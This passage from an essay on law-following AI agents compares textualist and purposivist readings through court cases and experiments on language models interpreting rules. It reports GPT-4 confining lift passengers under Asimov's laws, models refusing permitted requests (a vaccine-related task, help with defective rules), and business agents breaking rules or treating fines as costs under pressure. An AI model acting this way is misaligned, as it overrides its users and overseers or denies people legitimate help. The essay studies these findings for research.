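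The court had chosen the answer that most lawyers preferred in 143 of the 180 disputes, or 79 per cent. The majority of liberal lawyers agreed with the majority of other lawyers in 94 per cent of disputes. In a further analysis using language models, Martínez found no significant link between the judges' politics and the political direction of their decisions. Martínez concludes that judges who claim to follow the text usually sincerely try to, and that most of their mistakes look like ordinary errors of judgment.

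Martínez studied different cases from Brudney and Baum, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Many of Martínez's disputes concerned contracts, wills and other documents of little political interest, and in all of them the judge had said that the text had a plain meaning. The experiment also tested whether readers agree about ordinary meaning, not whether a purposivist would have decided the case differently. Together the studies suggest that text guides judges fairly well in everyday disputes and less well when the justices care strongly about who wins.

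The remaining fifth of cases should still matter to a developer. An agent that always gave the answer most lawyers preferred would have disagreed with the court in 37 of these 180 disputes, even with no bias and no dispute about textualism.

### Which orders resemble court cases

Nearly all of this evidence comes from litigation, and as Baude and Sachs pointed out, people rarely litigate easy questions. Manning (2015) likewise says the debate over interpretive methods concerns the difficult issues that typically reach court. The Supreme Court is even more selective, generally agreeing to hear fewer than 1 per cent of the cases that losing parties bring to it (City Journal, 2026). Disagreements on the Court therefore greatly overstate how often the choice of method would change an agent's response to ordinary instructions.

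Even these unusually hard cases often produce broad agreement. *How the Roberts Court Has Changed Labor and Employment Law* reports that about half of the Supreme Court's decisions are unanimous or have only one or two dissenters, while about a fifth are decided five to four. The justices hold different views about interpretation, so those views evidently do not determine their votes in many hard cases.

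Justices seem to agree far less in important cases than in the average Supreme Court case. The same article looks separately at the Roberts Court's most significant labour and employment decisions. In all but one of them, every conservative justice voted for the result that favoured employers and every liberal justice voted for the result that favoured employees.

Linguistic difficulty may not explain the difference. In Martínez's experiment, lawyers agreed with one another slightly more about Supreme Court disputes (79 per cent on average) than about district court disputes (76 per cent). Supreme Court justices may divide over a case because of how much depends on it, as well as how much room the statute leaves for interpretation.

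The relocation objection concerns orders whose refusal would matter politically. Some of these are easy to judge, such as an order to kill an election candidate. But when an important order comes with a serious legal argument, opponents often sue within days, and the dispute goes through the same selection as other litigation. For these orders, court cases are a reasonable guide to how much lawyers will disagree. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its choice of method hardly ever matters, even though it may matter in the few cases that voters hear about.

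### Textualists who disagree with each other

Choosing a method does not settle how an agent will apply it. Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia (2023), in *Textualism's Defining Moment*, count at least twelve categories of choices a textualist must make in hard cases. They think textualist theory gives no clear answers about these choices, and that the Supreme Court's textualists are divided as a result.

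*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) shows such a division. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against someone "because of" that person's sex. Justice Gorsuch, a textualist, wrote for a six-justice majority that this protects employees who are fired for being gay or transgender. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who was attracted to men, the employee's sex is one cause of the decision, and Gorsuch read "because of" to require no more than that.

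Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood a ban on sex discrimination to cover sexual orientation, and compared the majority's opinion to a pirate ship flying a textualist flag. Justice Kavanaugh, also dissenting, argued that Gorsuch had pieced together the literal meaning of separate words instead of asking what people ordinarily mean by the whole phrase. Gorsuch, Alito and Kavanaugh all claimed to follow the text, but they disagreed about whether to read words separately or together, and about how much it matters that readers in 1964 did not expect the result.

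Gorsuch also relied on earlier decisions about what "because of" means. *Is Textualism at War with Statutory Precedent?* argues that this is normal, and that Alito, Thomas and Kavanaugh have all used precedent to interpret apparently ordinary words. A textualist agent therefore has to decide how much weight to give each precedent.

Purposivists could have disagreed about *Bostock* too. Protecting gay men does little for Congress's purpose if that purpose was to open jobs to women, but serves it well if the purpose was to make an employee's sex irrelevant at work.

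The tariff decision of February 2026 divided textualists again. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to deal with certain emergencies, and President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Gorsuch and Justice Barrett, both textualists, were in the majority, while Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

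Six justices accepted several arguments about the Act's wording. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the provision, and none of the others involves raising money. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make part of the Act unconstitutional. Defenders of the tariffs argued that "regulate" sits between "compel" and "prohibit" in the list, so a president who may ban an import may also take the milder step of charging for it. The majority replied that taxing is a different kind of power rather than a milder form of banning.

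The six justices in the majority also gave different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before it gives the executive a power of great economic and political importance. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Jackson would also have consulted the committee reports on the Act.

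Judges in this case who shared a method reached opposite results, while some who used different methods agreed. If a customs agency had told a textualist AI agent to collect these tariffs in 2025, the agency could have predicted the agent's answer only if it also knew how the agent read lists of verbs and whether it applied the major questions doctrine.

Neither decision fits the claim that textualism always helps conservatives. *Bostock* extended protection to gay and transgender workers, and the tariff decision went against a Republican president. Two famous cases are weaker evidence than 660, but they show that a developer could easily be wrong about which side its method will help.

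Textualists, too, could disagree about the order to stop the town's benefits. One might refuse to comply because nobody suspects most of the payments in particular. Another might comply because the statute sets no minimum level of suspicion, so an official who knows about a fraud ring can suspect every payment in the town at least slightly.

### The National Guard orders of 2025

In 2025 President Trump sent National Guard troops to several cities whose state governments objected. The Guard consists mostly of part-time soldiers whom state governors normally command. A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 12406, lets the president call them into federal service if there is an invasion, if there is a rebellion, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute" federal law. In Chicago, two lower courts rejected the claim that protests against immigration officers amounted to a rebellion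 or a danger of one, as GBH (2025), a Boston public broadcaster, reported. The Supreme Court case therefore depended on the third condition.

An AI agent at the Department of Defense that had to send troops under these orders would first have had to decide what "regular forces" means. The government said the phrase meant civilian officers who enforce federal law, such as immigration agents. The district judge in Chicago thought it meant the regular military, as opposed to the Guard. The choice matters because the president might easily run short of immigration agents in Chicago but would be unlikely to run short of soldiers.

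The Supreme Court considered the question in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). Illinois had accepted the government's reading and changed its position only after the justices themselves asked for further arguments about the phrase. An agent that relied on what both sides agreed on would have adopted a reading that the Court later rejected.

The Court's unsigned opinion concluded that "regular forces" likely means the military. It then reasoned in several steps:

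1. The president can use this part of the statute only if he is unable to execute the laws with the military.
2. That test makes sense only where the military could legally execute the laws in the first place.
3. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids soldiers to do so unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.
4. The government relied on the president's inherent power to protect federal staff and property. But it also maintained that such protection does not count as "executing the laws" under the Posse Comitatus Act.
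5. If protection does not count as executing the laws there, it probably does not count under the Guard statute either, because courts presume that Congress uses the same words in the same way in related statutes.

The government had therefore failed to show that it could use the Guard for this purpose, and the troops stayed off the streets of Chicago.

Justices who usually stress the text disagreed about these steps, though each looks like ordinary textual argument. Kavanaugh accepted that "regular forces" likely means the military, and voted against the government because the president had apparently not yet determined that the military was unable to do the job. He called the rest of the Court's analysis "complicated and debatable". Gorsuch thought the case raised too many unsettled questions to answer in a hurry, and would have decided it for the government on the reading that both parties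 originally shared.

Alito, joined by Thomas, disputed the second step. The statute applies when the president is "unable" to execute the laws with the regular forces, and does not specify the reason. People say that a driver with a suspended licence is unable to drive to work, even though the driver knows how. By the same reasoning, a president whom the Posse Comitatus Act forbids to use soldiers is unable to use them, so the ban could help the president meet the statute's condition for calling up the Guard.

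Even if "regular forces" meant civilian officers, the meaning of "unable" was still disputed. The district judge in Chicago took it to mean incapable. Alito replied that the president would then have to send every FBI agent and postal inspector in the country to Chicago before calling up the Guard, and he preferred to ask whether the president was "substantially impaired". The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had also rejected the strict reading in the California case.

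A textualist agent could thus take either meaning of "regular forces" and still end up on either side, depending on how it read "unable".

A purposivist agent would have had similar difficulty. If the statute exists to get federal law enforced when ordinary means fail, serious violence against federal officers is a reason to send the Guard. If it exists to keep soldiers out of policing except as a last resort, the agent should hesitate. But even that aim does not clearly favour refusal. Kavanaugh warned that the Court's decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more often than the Guard. Alito complained that under the Court's reading, Guard members could arrest migrants but not protect a building, although Americans have traditionally been more comfortable with soldiers as guards than as police.

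Textualist theory tends to discourage arguments from consequences like these, but Krishnakumar (2026), in *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, finds that textualist judges have long used them. Kavanaugh's opinion includes one about a mob threatening to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia before the military can arrive. An agent trained on textualist judges' writing as well as textualist theory would probably learn to argue this way too.

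An agent guided by precedent would at first have found little, because the Supreme Court had never interpreted this part of the statute. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Court had held, under an earlier law on calling up state militias, that the decision whether an emergency exists "belongs exclusively to the President". Alito considered *Martin* the most relevant precedent, but the district judge in Chicago thought later cases had overtaken it.

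The table below follows the cases in California, Oregon and Illinois. Hypothetically, on each date an official tells the agent to send Guard troops to the city named, to protect federal staff and buildings. The textualist and purposivist agents interpret the statute themselves and ignore the new rulings, so the table shows the effect of each method. The last agent obeys any court order that binds its department and otherwise follows the latest ruling that binds courts in that region. "Either way" means a competent lawyer could defend both answers.

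| Date in 2025 and city | What had just happened | Textualist agent | Purposivist agent | Agent following the latest binding ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June, Los Angeles | The president called up the California Guard. | Either way: depends on "regular forces" and "unable". | Either way: depends on which aim it credits. | Either way, leaning towards sending because of the 1827 decision. |
| 12 June, Los Angeles | A district judge ruled the call-up illegal, but the Ninth Circuit suspended that order the same day. | Either way. | Either way. | Either way, leaning towards sending while the order is suspended. |
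| 19 June, Los Angeles | The Ninth Circuit let the deployment continue and gave the president's judgment great weight. | Either way. | Either way. | Sends the troops. |
| 4 October, Portland | A district judge blocked the call-up of the Oregon Guard, finding that recent protests had been small. | Probably refuses, but either way if a legal ban counts as inability. | Probably refuses, unless it believes the president's account of the violence. | Refuses. |
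| 5 October, Chicago | The president had called up 300 Illinois Guard members, and now added troops from Texas. | Either way. | Either way. | Either way: the Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in Illinois. |
| 9 October, Chicago | A district judge blocked the call-up and the deployment. | Either way. | Either way. | Refuses. |
| 16 October, Chicago | The Seventh Circuit, the regional appeals court, let the Illinois Guard stay in federal service but not deploy. | Either way. | Either way. | Refuses to deploy them. |
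| 20 October, Portland | A Ninth Circuit panel suspended the order of 4 October by two votes to one, but a second order still barred deployment. | Probably refuses, as on 4 October. | Probably refuses, as on 4 October. | Refuses, though the reasoning of the panel's majority supports the president. |
| 28 October, Portland | The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and cancelled the decision of 20 October. | Probably refuses. | Probably refuses. | Refuses. |
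| 23 December, Chicago | The Supreme Court left the ban on deployment in place. | Either way on the words alone. | Either way. | Refuses, unless another law lets soldiers enforce the law there. |

Other lawyers might fill in some of these cells differently, but it would be hard to find a date on which textualism and purposivism clearly required opposite answers. In Los Angeles and Chicago, each method supports both answers. In Portland, both methods lean towards refusal, mainly because of the judge's findings about the protests.

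The facts were also disputed in Chicago. Alito relied on sworn statements from federal officials, and noted that more than 30 officers had been injured by early October. The district judge distrusted those statements, partly because the officials had not mentioned that grand juries refused to indict three of the people arrested. Two agents who read "regular forces" and "unable" the same way could still disagree about whether to send the troops, because one trusted the officials and the other trusted the judge.

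The agent that follows binding rulings has the clearest instructions. It has a firm answer on seven of the ten dates, all but the first two and 5 October. Its answers also differ by place. On 9 October it would have refused to send troops to Chicago, although the Ninth Circuit's ruling would still have allowed it to send them to Los Angeles under the same statute.

Even the December order leaves some doubt, because it was an interim ruling about what the law "likely" means. Kavanaugh expected lower courts to treat it as precedent in similar cases until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise, but noted that the government could return with new arguments. *Trump v. Illinois*, a student law review article about the decision, also describes its conclusions as tentative. An agent told to send the Guard to another city in January 2026 would probably have refused, but it would have had to check whether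 the president had made the finding Kavanaugh considered missing, and whether he had invoked another law, such as the Insurrection Act.

### How much of the influence lies in the method

For politically important orders, the developer's influence seems to come less from choosing between textualism and purposivism than from how the agent applies its method. In the Guard cases, the answer depended on four questions that neither textualism nor purposivism settles: what "regular forces" means, whether a legal ban makes a president "unable" to act, how much to defer to the president, and whose account of the violence to believe.

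The Guard statute may exaggerate this, because its words are old and vague and no higher court had explained them. When a statute's clear words conflict with its purpose, as with Fuller's passenger asleep in the railway station, the method decides the case. But Gluck and Posner's interviews suggest that few judges follow either method so strictly. The choice of method would matter even less for a developer who copied the moderate versions that most judges use.

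Whether the agent follows courts matters more than whether it is textualist. From 9 October onwards, an agent bound by court rulings would have refused to send troops to Chicago. An agent that trusted its own reading might have sent them, whichever method it used. Binding the agent to court rulings reduces the developer's influence once a court has ruled, but not in the first days of a dispute. In Los Angeles, troops were on the streets well before the Ninth Circuit ruled on 19 June.

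The relocation objection is right that methods can give different answers, but the two best-known methods differ too little and too unpredictably to give a developer much deliberate control over politics. A company that wanted to help the president could not have relied on making its agent textualist, because textualists disagreed about both the tariffs and the Guard. It would have done better to train the agent to defer to officials about facts, or to read words like "unable" broadly whenever the executive relied on them.

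This should give defenders of law-following AI little comfort, because outsiders can detect such habits less easily than a published commitment to textualism. The developer may not know about them either. Someone who builds a textualist agent for the benefits agency will not know whether it reads "suspects" strictly or loosely until somebody tests it on orders like the one about the town.

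## What language models do when told, or not told, how to read a rule

Researchers can give a language model the same rule and facts under different instructions and count how often its answer changes, a comparison that scholars cannot make with human judges. They can also leave the instruction out and see which method the answer resembles. These experiments help show whether an agent follows the method of interpretation its developer names, and what it does when the developer names none.

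### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment. It concerns Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against the developer's principles during training. If a principle is to minimise harm, the model may count only physical harm, or it may include damage to someone's reputation. The reading it adopts will shape the trained system, although nobody wrote that reading down.

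He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023 and reworded them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity." They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as judges. Each judge read a rule, a real user's message to a chatbot, and the chatbot's response, and had to answer yes or no to whether the response complied. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection. The researchers tried all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, and the five most disputed rules on 5,000.

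For those five rules, the judges worked under 13 conditions. They received no guidance in one and a different interpretive strategy in each of the other 12. The "narrow" strategy, which represents textualism, is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The "broad" strategy, which represents purposivism, is to ask what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted, even if that means departing from the literal text. Few of the appeals judges Gluck and Posner interviewed would depart from the text that way. The other ten strategies adapt canons from *Reading Law*, a treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner.

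To measure disagreement, He and colleagues use entropy. If p is the share of judges who answer yes, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two, which is close to the maximum of 1 for an even split. For example, if three of the five models judged that the order to stop the town's benefits was legal and two judged that it was illegal, the entropy would be 0.97. It would be the same if the sides were reversed, because entropy measures how much the judges disagree, not which of them is right.

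### What the models did without a method

With no guidance, the model judges often disagreed. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge differed from the others in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule, which divided the judges in 94 per cent of conversations, was that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. A rule that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit divided them in 86 per cent. A rule about respecting freedom of thought, one of the least disputed, still divided them in 21 per cent.

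For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot for a soup recipe and gets one. A judge that takes the equality rule literally may find a breach, because the recipe recognises no right to anything. Another may decide that the rule does not apply. Constitutional AI, as He and colleagues point out, does not explicitly check whether a rule applies to the situation.

He and colleagues also tested whether models lean towards one reading by default. They took the conversations in which the narrow and broad strategies led a model to opposite answers, then checked which of the two the model gave when it had no strategy. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, some more strongly than others. The leaning also varied by rule. Broad readings dominated entirely for the rule on minimising existential risks, but most of the models leaned narrow for a rule on avoiding toxicity, racism and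 sexism. They conclude that leaving out a strategy does not give a neutral baseline, which supports the argument that a developer who specifies no method leaves the choice to training.

Their opening example shows how far a broad reading can go. They told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple later asked to go down to the lobby, the model shut them in the lift to protect them and kept the doors closed when told that 16 hours had passed.

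It is less clear where such leanings come from. Caputo quotes a warning from the researchers behind Constitutional AI, who thought that telling a model to do what is good for humanity left the interpretation to the model. They presumed that its pretraining data (the text it first learned from) somehow determined the result.

Models may get some of this leaning from the way ordinary people read rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments on a rule that forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone who enters in brand new shoes breaks the letter of the rule but not its spirit, while someone who enters barefoot with filthy feet does the reverse. People's verdicts depend on both the wording and the purpose, and earlier work found that they correlate very highly with those of language models. An agent that isn't told how to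 read the law may therefore read a benefits statute roughly as a layperson reads a house rule, which no school of judges claims to do.

The agency can't predict which way its agent will decide from a broad leaning alone, because the decision depends on which purpose the agent attributes to the benefits statute.

### What naming a method changed

Naming a strategy usually reduced disagreement. The table gives the average entropy for each of the five most disputed rules in the main test by He and colleagues.

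| What the response must do | No method | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
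| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Averaged over the five rules, the entropy fell from 0.67 with no method to 0.58 under the narrow strategy and 0.59 under the broad one. So telling all five models to read like textualists, or all five to read like purposivists, removed only about an eighth of their disagreement. The narrow strategy barely reduced disagreement on the equality rule, and the broad strategy slightly increased it on the rule about human control.

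Individual canons sometimes did much better. The canon that mentioning one thing excludes others cut the entropy on the equality rule from 0.81 to 0.55. But it made no difference on the rule about caution, where reading the parts of a rule so that they fit together worked best. No strategy worked best for every rule, so a developer that wanted consistency would have to pick canons rule by rule.

An instruction can also create disagreement on cases where the models already agreed. To account for this, He and colleagues took the average fall in entropy among conversations that had divided the judges and subtracted the average rise among those that had not. For the rule on humanity's benefit, the result was positive for only one of the 12 strategies.

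Both the narrow and the broad strategy reversed many of the answers each model had given without guidance. But the models responded differently, so they often still disagreed when given the same method. The Supreme Court's textualists also disagreed with one another in *Bostock* and the tariff case, despite sharing a method.

These results are limited evidence about law. A company's principles are mostly vaguer than statutes and come without definitions, earlier decisions or a record of what the drafters meant. He and colleagues tested the strategies only on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The models they used date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations behind the best current ones. They also did not check whether the narrow strategy produced the answers a competent textualist would give.

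Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a request connected with vaccines that OpenAI's models consistently refused. Those refusals broke the company's written specification, which states that "no topic is off limits" and, in a closely similar example, calls for writing a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. In another of the paper's examples, the models disagreed sharply, yet every answer complied with the specification.

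### Newer models and longer rules

Two 2026 studies repeat parts of this work on newer models, again using company-style principles rather than statutes. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including two small versions of GPT-5.4, a written principle and two chatbot answers, and asked which answer the principle favoured. When two different models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on the better answer 73 per cent of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time, so disagreement within a model was about 70 per cent as common as disagreement between models.

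This complicates the worry that a developer can put one method into every copy of an agent. If 100 benefits offices use the same agent and it answers close questions inconsistently, some will stop payments and others will not. The inconsistency spreads the risk of error, but a claimant whose payment stops because of random variation has even less reason to accept the result than one whose payment stops because of a bad legal theory.

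Clifford and colleagues also tested two ways of combining the principles into a decision. In one, a language model read the whole list and decided, and in the other, each principle had one vote and the majority won. The two methods gave the same decision only 73 per cent of the time. The list did not specify which principles outweigh others, so the model supplied its own ranking. An agent given a list of canons with no order of priority must also supply its own.

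*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) reports far more success in getting models to agree. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco on systems that detect harmful conversations, first gave models a one-paragraph definition of a category such as harassment. They then gave them a detailed document with required elements, decision steps and worked examples, which for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Under the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations. Under the long ones, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell 57-fold.

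Their rates are much lower than He and colleagues' partly because most of the conversations were plainly harmless. But the models also agreed with each other more often than people did. On a set of harmful requests, three people who read the long document on non-violent crime were not unanimous in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three leading models. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 disagreed with the others far more often than the larger versions did, so an agency that buys a cheap model may not get the same consistency.

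These results suggest that current models can follow detailed interpretive instructions closely. However, the instructions worked because they settled borderline questions in advance, such as whether fiction without a real target counts as harassment. A model told to follow ordinary meaning has to decide all those questions itself.

### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues also tried to reduce disagreement by changing the rule instead of the method. They prompted one model with each of the 12 strategies in turn to simulate 12 interpreters. A smaller model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones on which the interpreters agreed. In one version, the smaller model revised the rule over several rounds. In another, the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding wordings that produced agreement and stayed close to the original text.

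On the five chosen rules, the process reduced the entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10 on conversations it had not used. But some revisions changed what the rule required. One rule said a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and its revision said only that a response must not promote or condone them. A chatbot that answers a history question about slavery without condemning it might break the original rule but would satisfy the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings still saw no substantial change.

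The version without reinforcement learning could badly distort a rule. It turned one about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a demand that every response "include at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Models can apply the new rule consistently, since it is easy to tell whether a response contains a song. He and colleagues cite such failures as a reason for people to review the final wording.

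A company may rewrite its own principles, but it has no authority to amend a benefits statute. It could instead give its agent a private guide stating that a suspicion of fraud must concern the particular payment. Berlin and Swanda's results suggest that a current model would follow such a guide consistently. But the company would then be deciding the question on which lawyers disagree about the town. Government agencies also clarify vague statutes through regulations and published guidance, but the legislature gave them the power to do so.

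If the developer gives only a general instruction to be textualist, much of the decision still depends on the model's training. A detailed guide gives the developer real control over the outcome, but it also requires the developer to make the political judgments that having the AI follow the law was supposed to avoid.

### Models in the judge's seat

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. Posner and Saran call it a formalist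 judge, meaning one that applies the legal rules and ignores everything else.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Eric Posner gave in April 2026, describes a later experiment with a similar result. The task was to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and made occasional mistakes, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without error. This is encouraging for a developer of law-following AI, because an agent that ignores how likeable the parties are and gets a complicated rule right every time is doing what the proposal asks.

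Formalism in this sense is compatible with the broad leaning that He and colleagues found. A judge can follow precedent faithfully and still read a vague rule according to its purpose. The war crimes experiment gave the model a precedent to follow and tested whether it would set legal authority aside out of sympathy. It shows little about how the same model would read "any payment it suspects to be fraudulent" without a precedent.

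Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges, and failed. Posner's lecture suggests this may be because models learn from what he calls the "official story" of law, the formal reasons judges give in their opinions. Judges rarely write that they ruled for a defendant because they felt sorry for him, so a model has few examples to imitate. Textualism should be easier to imitate, because textualist judges explain their method at length. But a model would learn how textualists justify their decisions, and Brudney and Baum's findings suggest that those justifications can fit whatever result a judge prefers.

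Other instructions have strong effects. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in about 50,000 decisions. Each case set a legal rule against what seemed just. The models ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. A developer's instruction can therefore do more than intended. An agency that wants its agent to respect the statute's words might get one that treats any hardship as irrelevant, even where the statute requires officials to consider it.

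*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing methods of interpretation on current models. For its benchmark, LePhilBench, the researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, descriptions of unnamed Supreme Court justices. Each description placed a justice on 14 scales, such as whether law is separate from morality, and the model had to predict how that justice answered the main legal question in a real case. No published study appears to have told current models to be textualists or originalists on an unsettled statute and compared their answers with those of lawyers who hold those views.

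The test used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Without a description of a judicial philosophy, a model could only give the same answer for both sides, so it was right exactly half the time. With a description, average accuracy rose to 62 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71 per cent, while the smallest GPT-5.6 model did barely better than chance. The models could therefore use a judicial philosophy, but not very reliably.

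Without guidance, the models matched the majority opinion in 91 per cent of cases, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mostly to the models having memorised the Court's rulings. Even when given a dissenter's philosophy, the models predicted the dissenter's answer correctly only 41 per cent of the time. An agent told to be textualist may likewise repeat the answer it memorised from a famous case, and then defend it in textualist language. That would do little harm where the Supreme Court has ruled, since the agent ought to follow the Court anyway. But a developer that tested its agent on famous cases would learn mostly what the agent had memorised, and very little about how it would read a statute that no court has interpreted.

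### Answers that change with the question

Some American judges have asked chatbots what words in legal texts mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He later asked about the phrase "physically restrained". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) sets out the case for doing this. A model trained on vast amounts of ordinary writing might be better than a judge with a dictionary at approximating how most people read a text, and judges would have less chance to pick the dictionary with the definition they want.

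*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can judge what words ordinarily mean, and found that slight changes to a question's format could produce very different conclusions about the same words. The paper warns that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this.

In the benefits agency, the interested party would be the official who writes the order. The official could ask the agent to suspend payments "that the agency suspects because of the fraud ring", or to stop all payments in the town. The legal question is the same, but the first version suggests an answer. Clever wording can mislead a human clerk too, but an official cannot try 50 versions on a clerk in a minute and submit the one that works. A declared method gives little protection if the agent applies it differently depending on who phrased the question.

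That study tested older models, and stronger ones may answer more consistently. Berlin and Swanda's results give some reason to expect this, at least with detailed instructions. But they measured whether different models agreed about the same conversation, and models that agree can still change their answers when someone rewords the question.

### Attitudes to rules

An agent's behaviour also depends on how readily it treats a rule as binding, which no theory of interpretation covers. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests with the help of a language model and gave them to 18 model configurations from seven families. In each, a user asked for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were sound. In the other requests, the rule-maker had no authority to make the rule, the rule was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling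 reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist under an authoritarian censor.

The models declined to help with 75.4 per cent of the requests about defective rules, either by refusing outright or by offering sympathy and general information that did not solve the user's problem. They declined 59.6 per cent of the requests that did not call for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. They often declined even when they recognised the defect in the rule. They discussed the defect in 57.5 per cent of their answers, though human reviewers thought the automated grader gave credit for this too easily.

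Pattison and colleagues treat this as a failure of moral reasoning. By the standard of law-following AI, much of it would be correct, because an unjust law can still be valid and an agent bound by public law should not help people break it. But some of the rules' defects are legal. A rule may have no legal force if the body that made it exceeded its powers, and the models gave useful help in only about a third of the cases about illegitimate authority. An agent with this habit might enforce a rule that an agency had no power to make. However, the study tested the models on requests from people subject to a rule, so it does not show how they would treat an official's order to apply one.

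One version of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7 per cent of the requests about defective rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58.0 per cent. Grok 4 also helped users evade a third of the sound rules, so it was mostly more permissive rather than better at telling good rules from bad. An agency that switched suppliers could get a model that treats rules very differently, without either company having announced how its model treats them.

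Models also differ in what they report about their own attitudes. In *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week*, 2026), Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt gave nine AI models versions of a well-known survey by the psychologist Tom Tyler. Tyler asked people whether they obeyed the law and tested four possible reasons: fear of punishment, personal morality, the disapproval of others, and a sense of obligation to obey law as such.

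When the models answered as human respondents, their attitudes were mostly alike and close to those of Tyler's average respondent, but they diverged sharply on the obligation to obey the law. Assigning a model a race or gender changed its answers substantially and sometimes reproduced stereotypes. When the models answered as AI systems doing their own tasks, all reported near-complete compliance with the law, but some expressed a strong sense of obligation while others were more neutral.

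This difference could matter when the law is unsettled. Two agents might both refuse a plainly illegal order, but the one with a weaker sense of obligation might be quicker to accept an official's doubtful argument that an order is legal. The survey cannot show whether that happens, because it records what models report about themselves.

Reported compliance can be a poor guide to how a model will behave. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as business agents and found that their compliance rates varied by 46 percentage points under identical conditions. Under deadline pressure, with no mandate in place, all twelve complied at most 9 per cent of the time. Some models, including versions of Gemini and Gemma, tended to treat a fine as a business cost once they knew its size, as O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman would. The study tested compliance with workplace rules,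 not the interpretation of statutes. Still, the town's payments are due on Friday, and an agent that reads the statute carefully on Monday may be less careful when an official tells it that time is running out.

### What a developer can promise

Training gives a model leanings that nobody announces. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that a model's legal analysis can seem neutral, which can keep the people who rely on it from noticing the choices behind it. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, goes further and calls the choice of a language model "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but the differences between models support the point. An agency that compares suppliers only on price and speed is still choosing how its statutes will be read.

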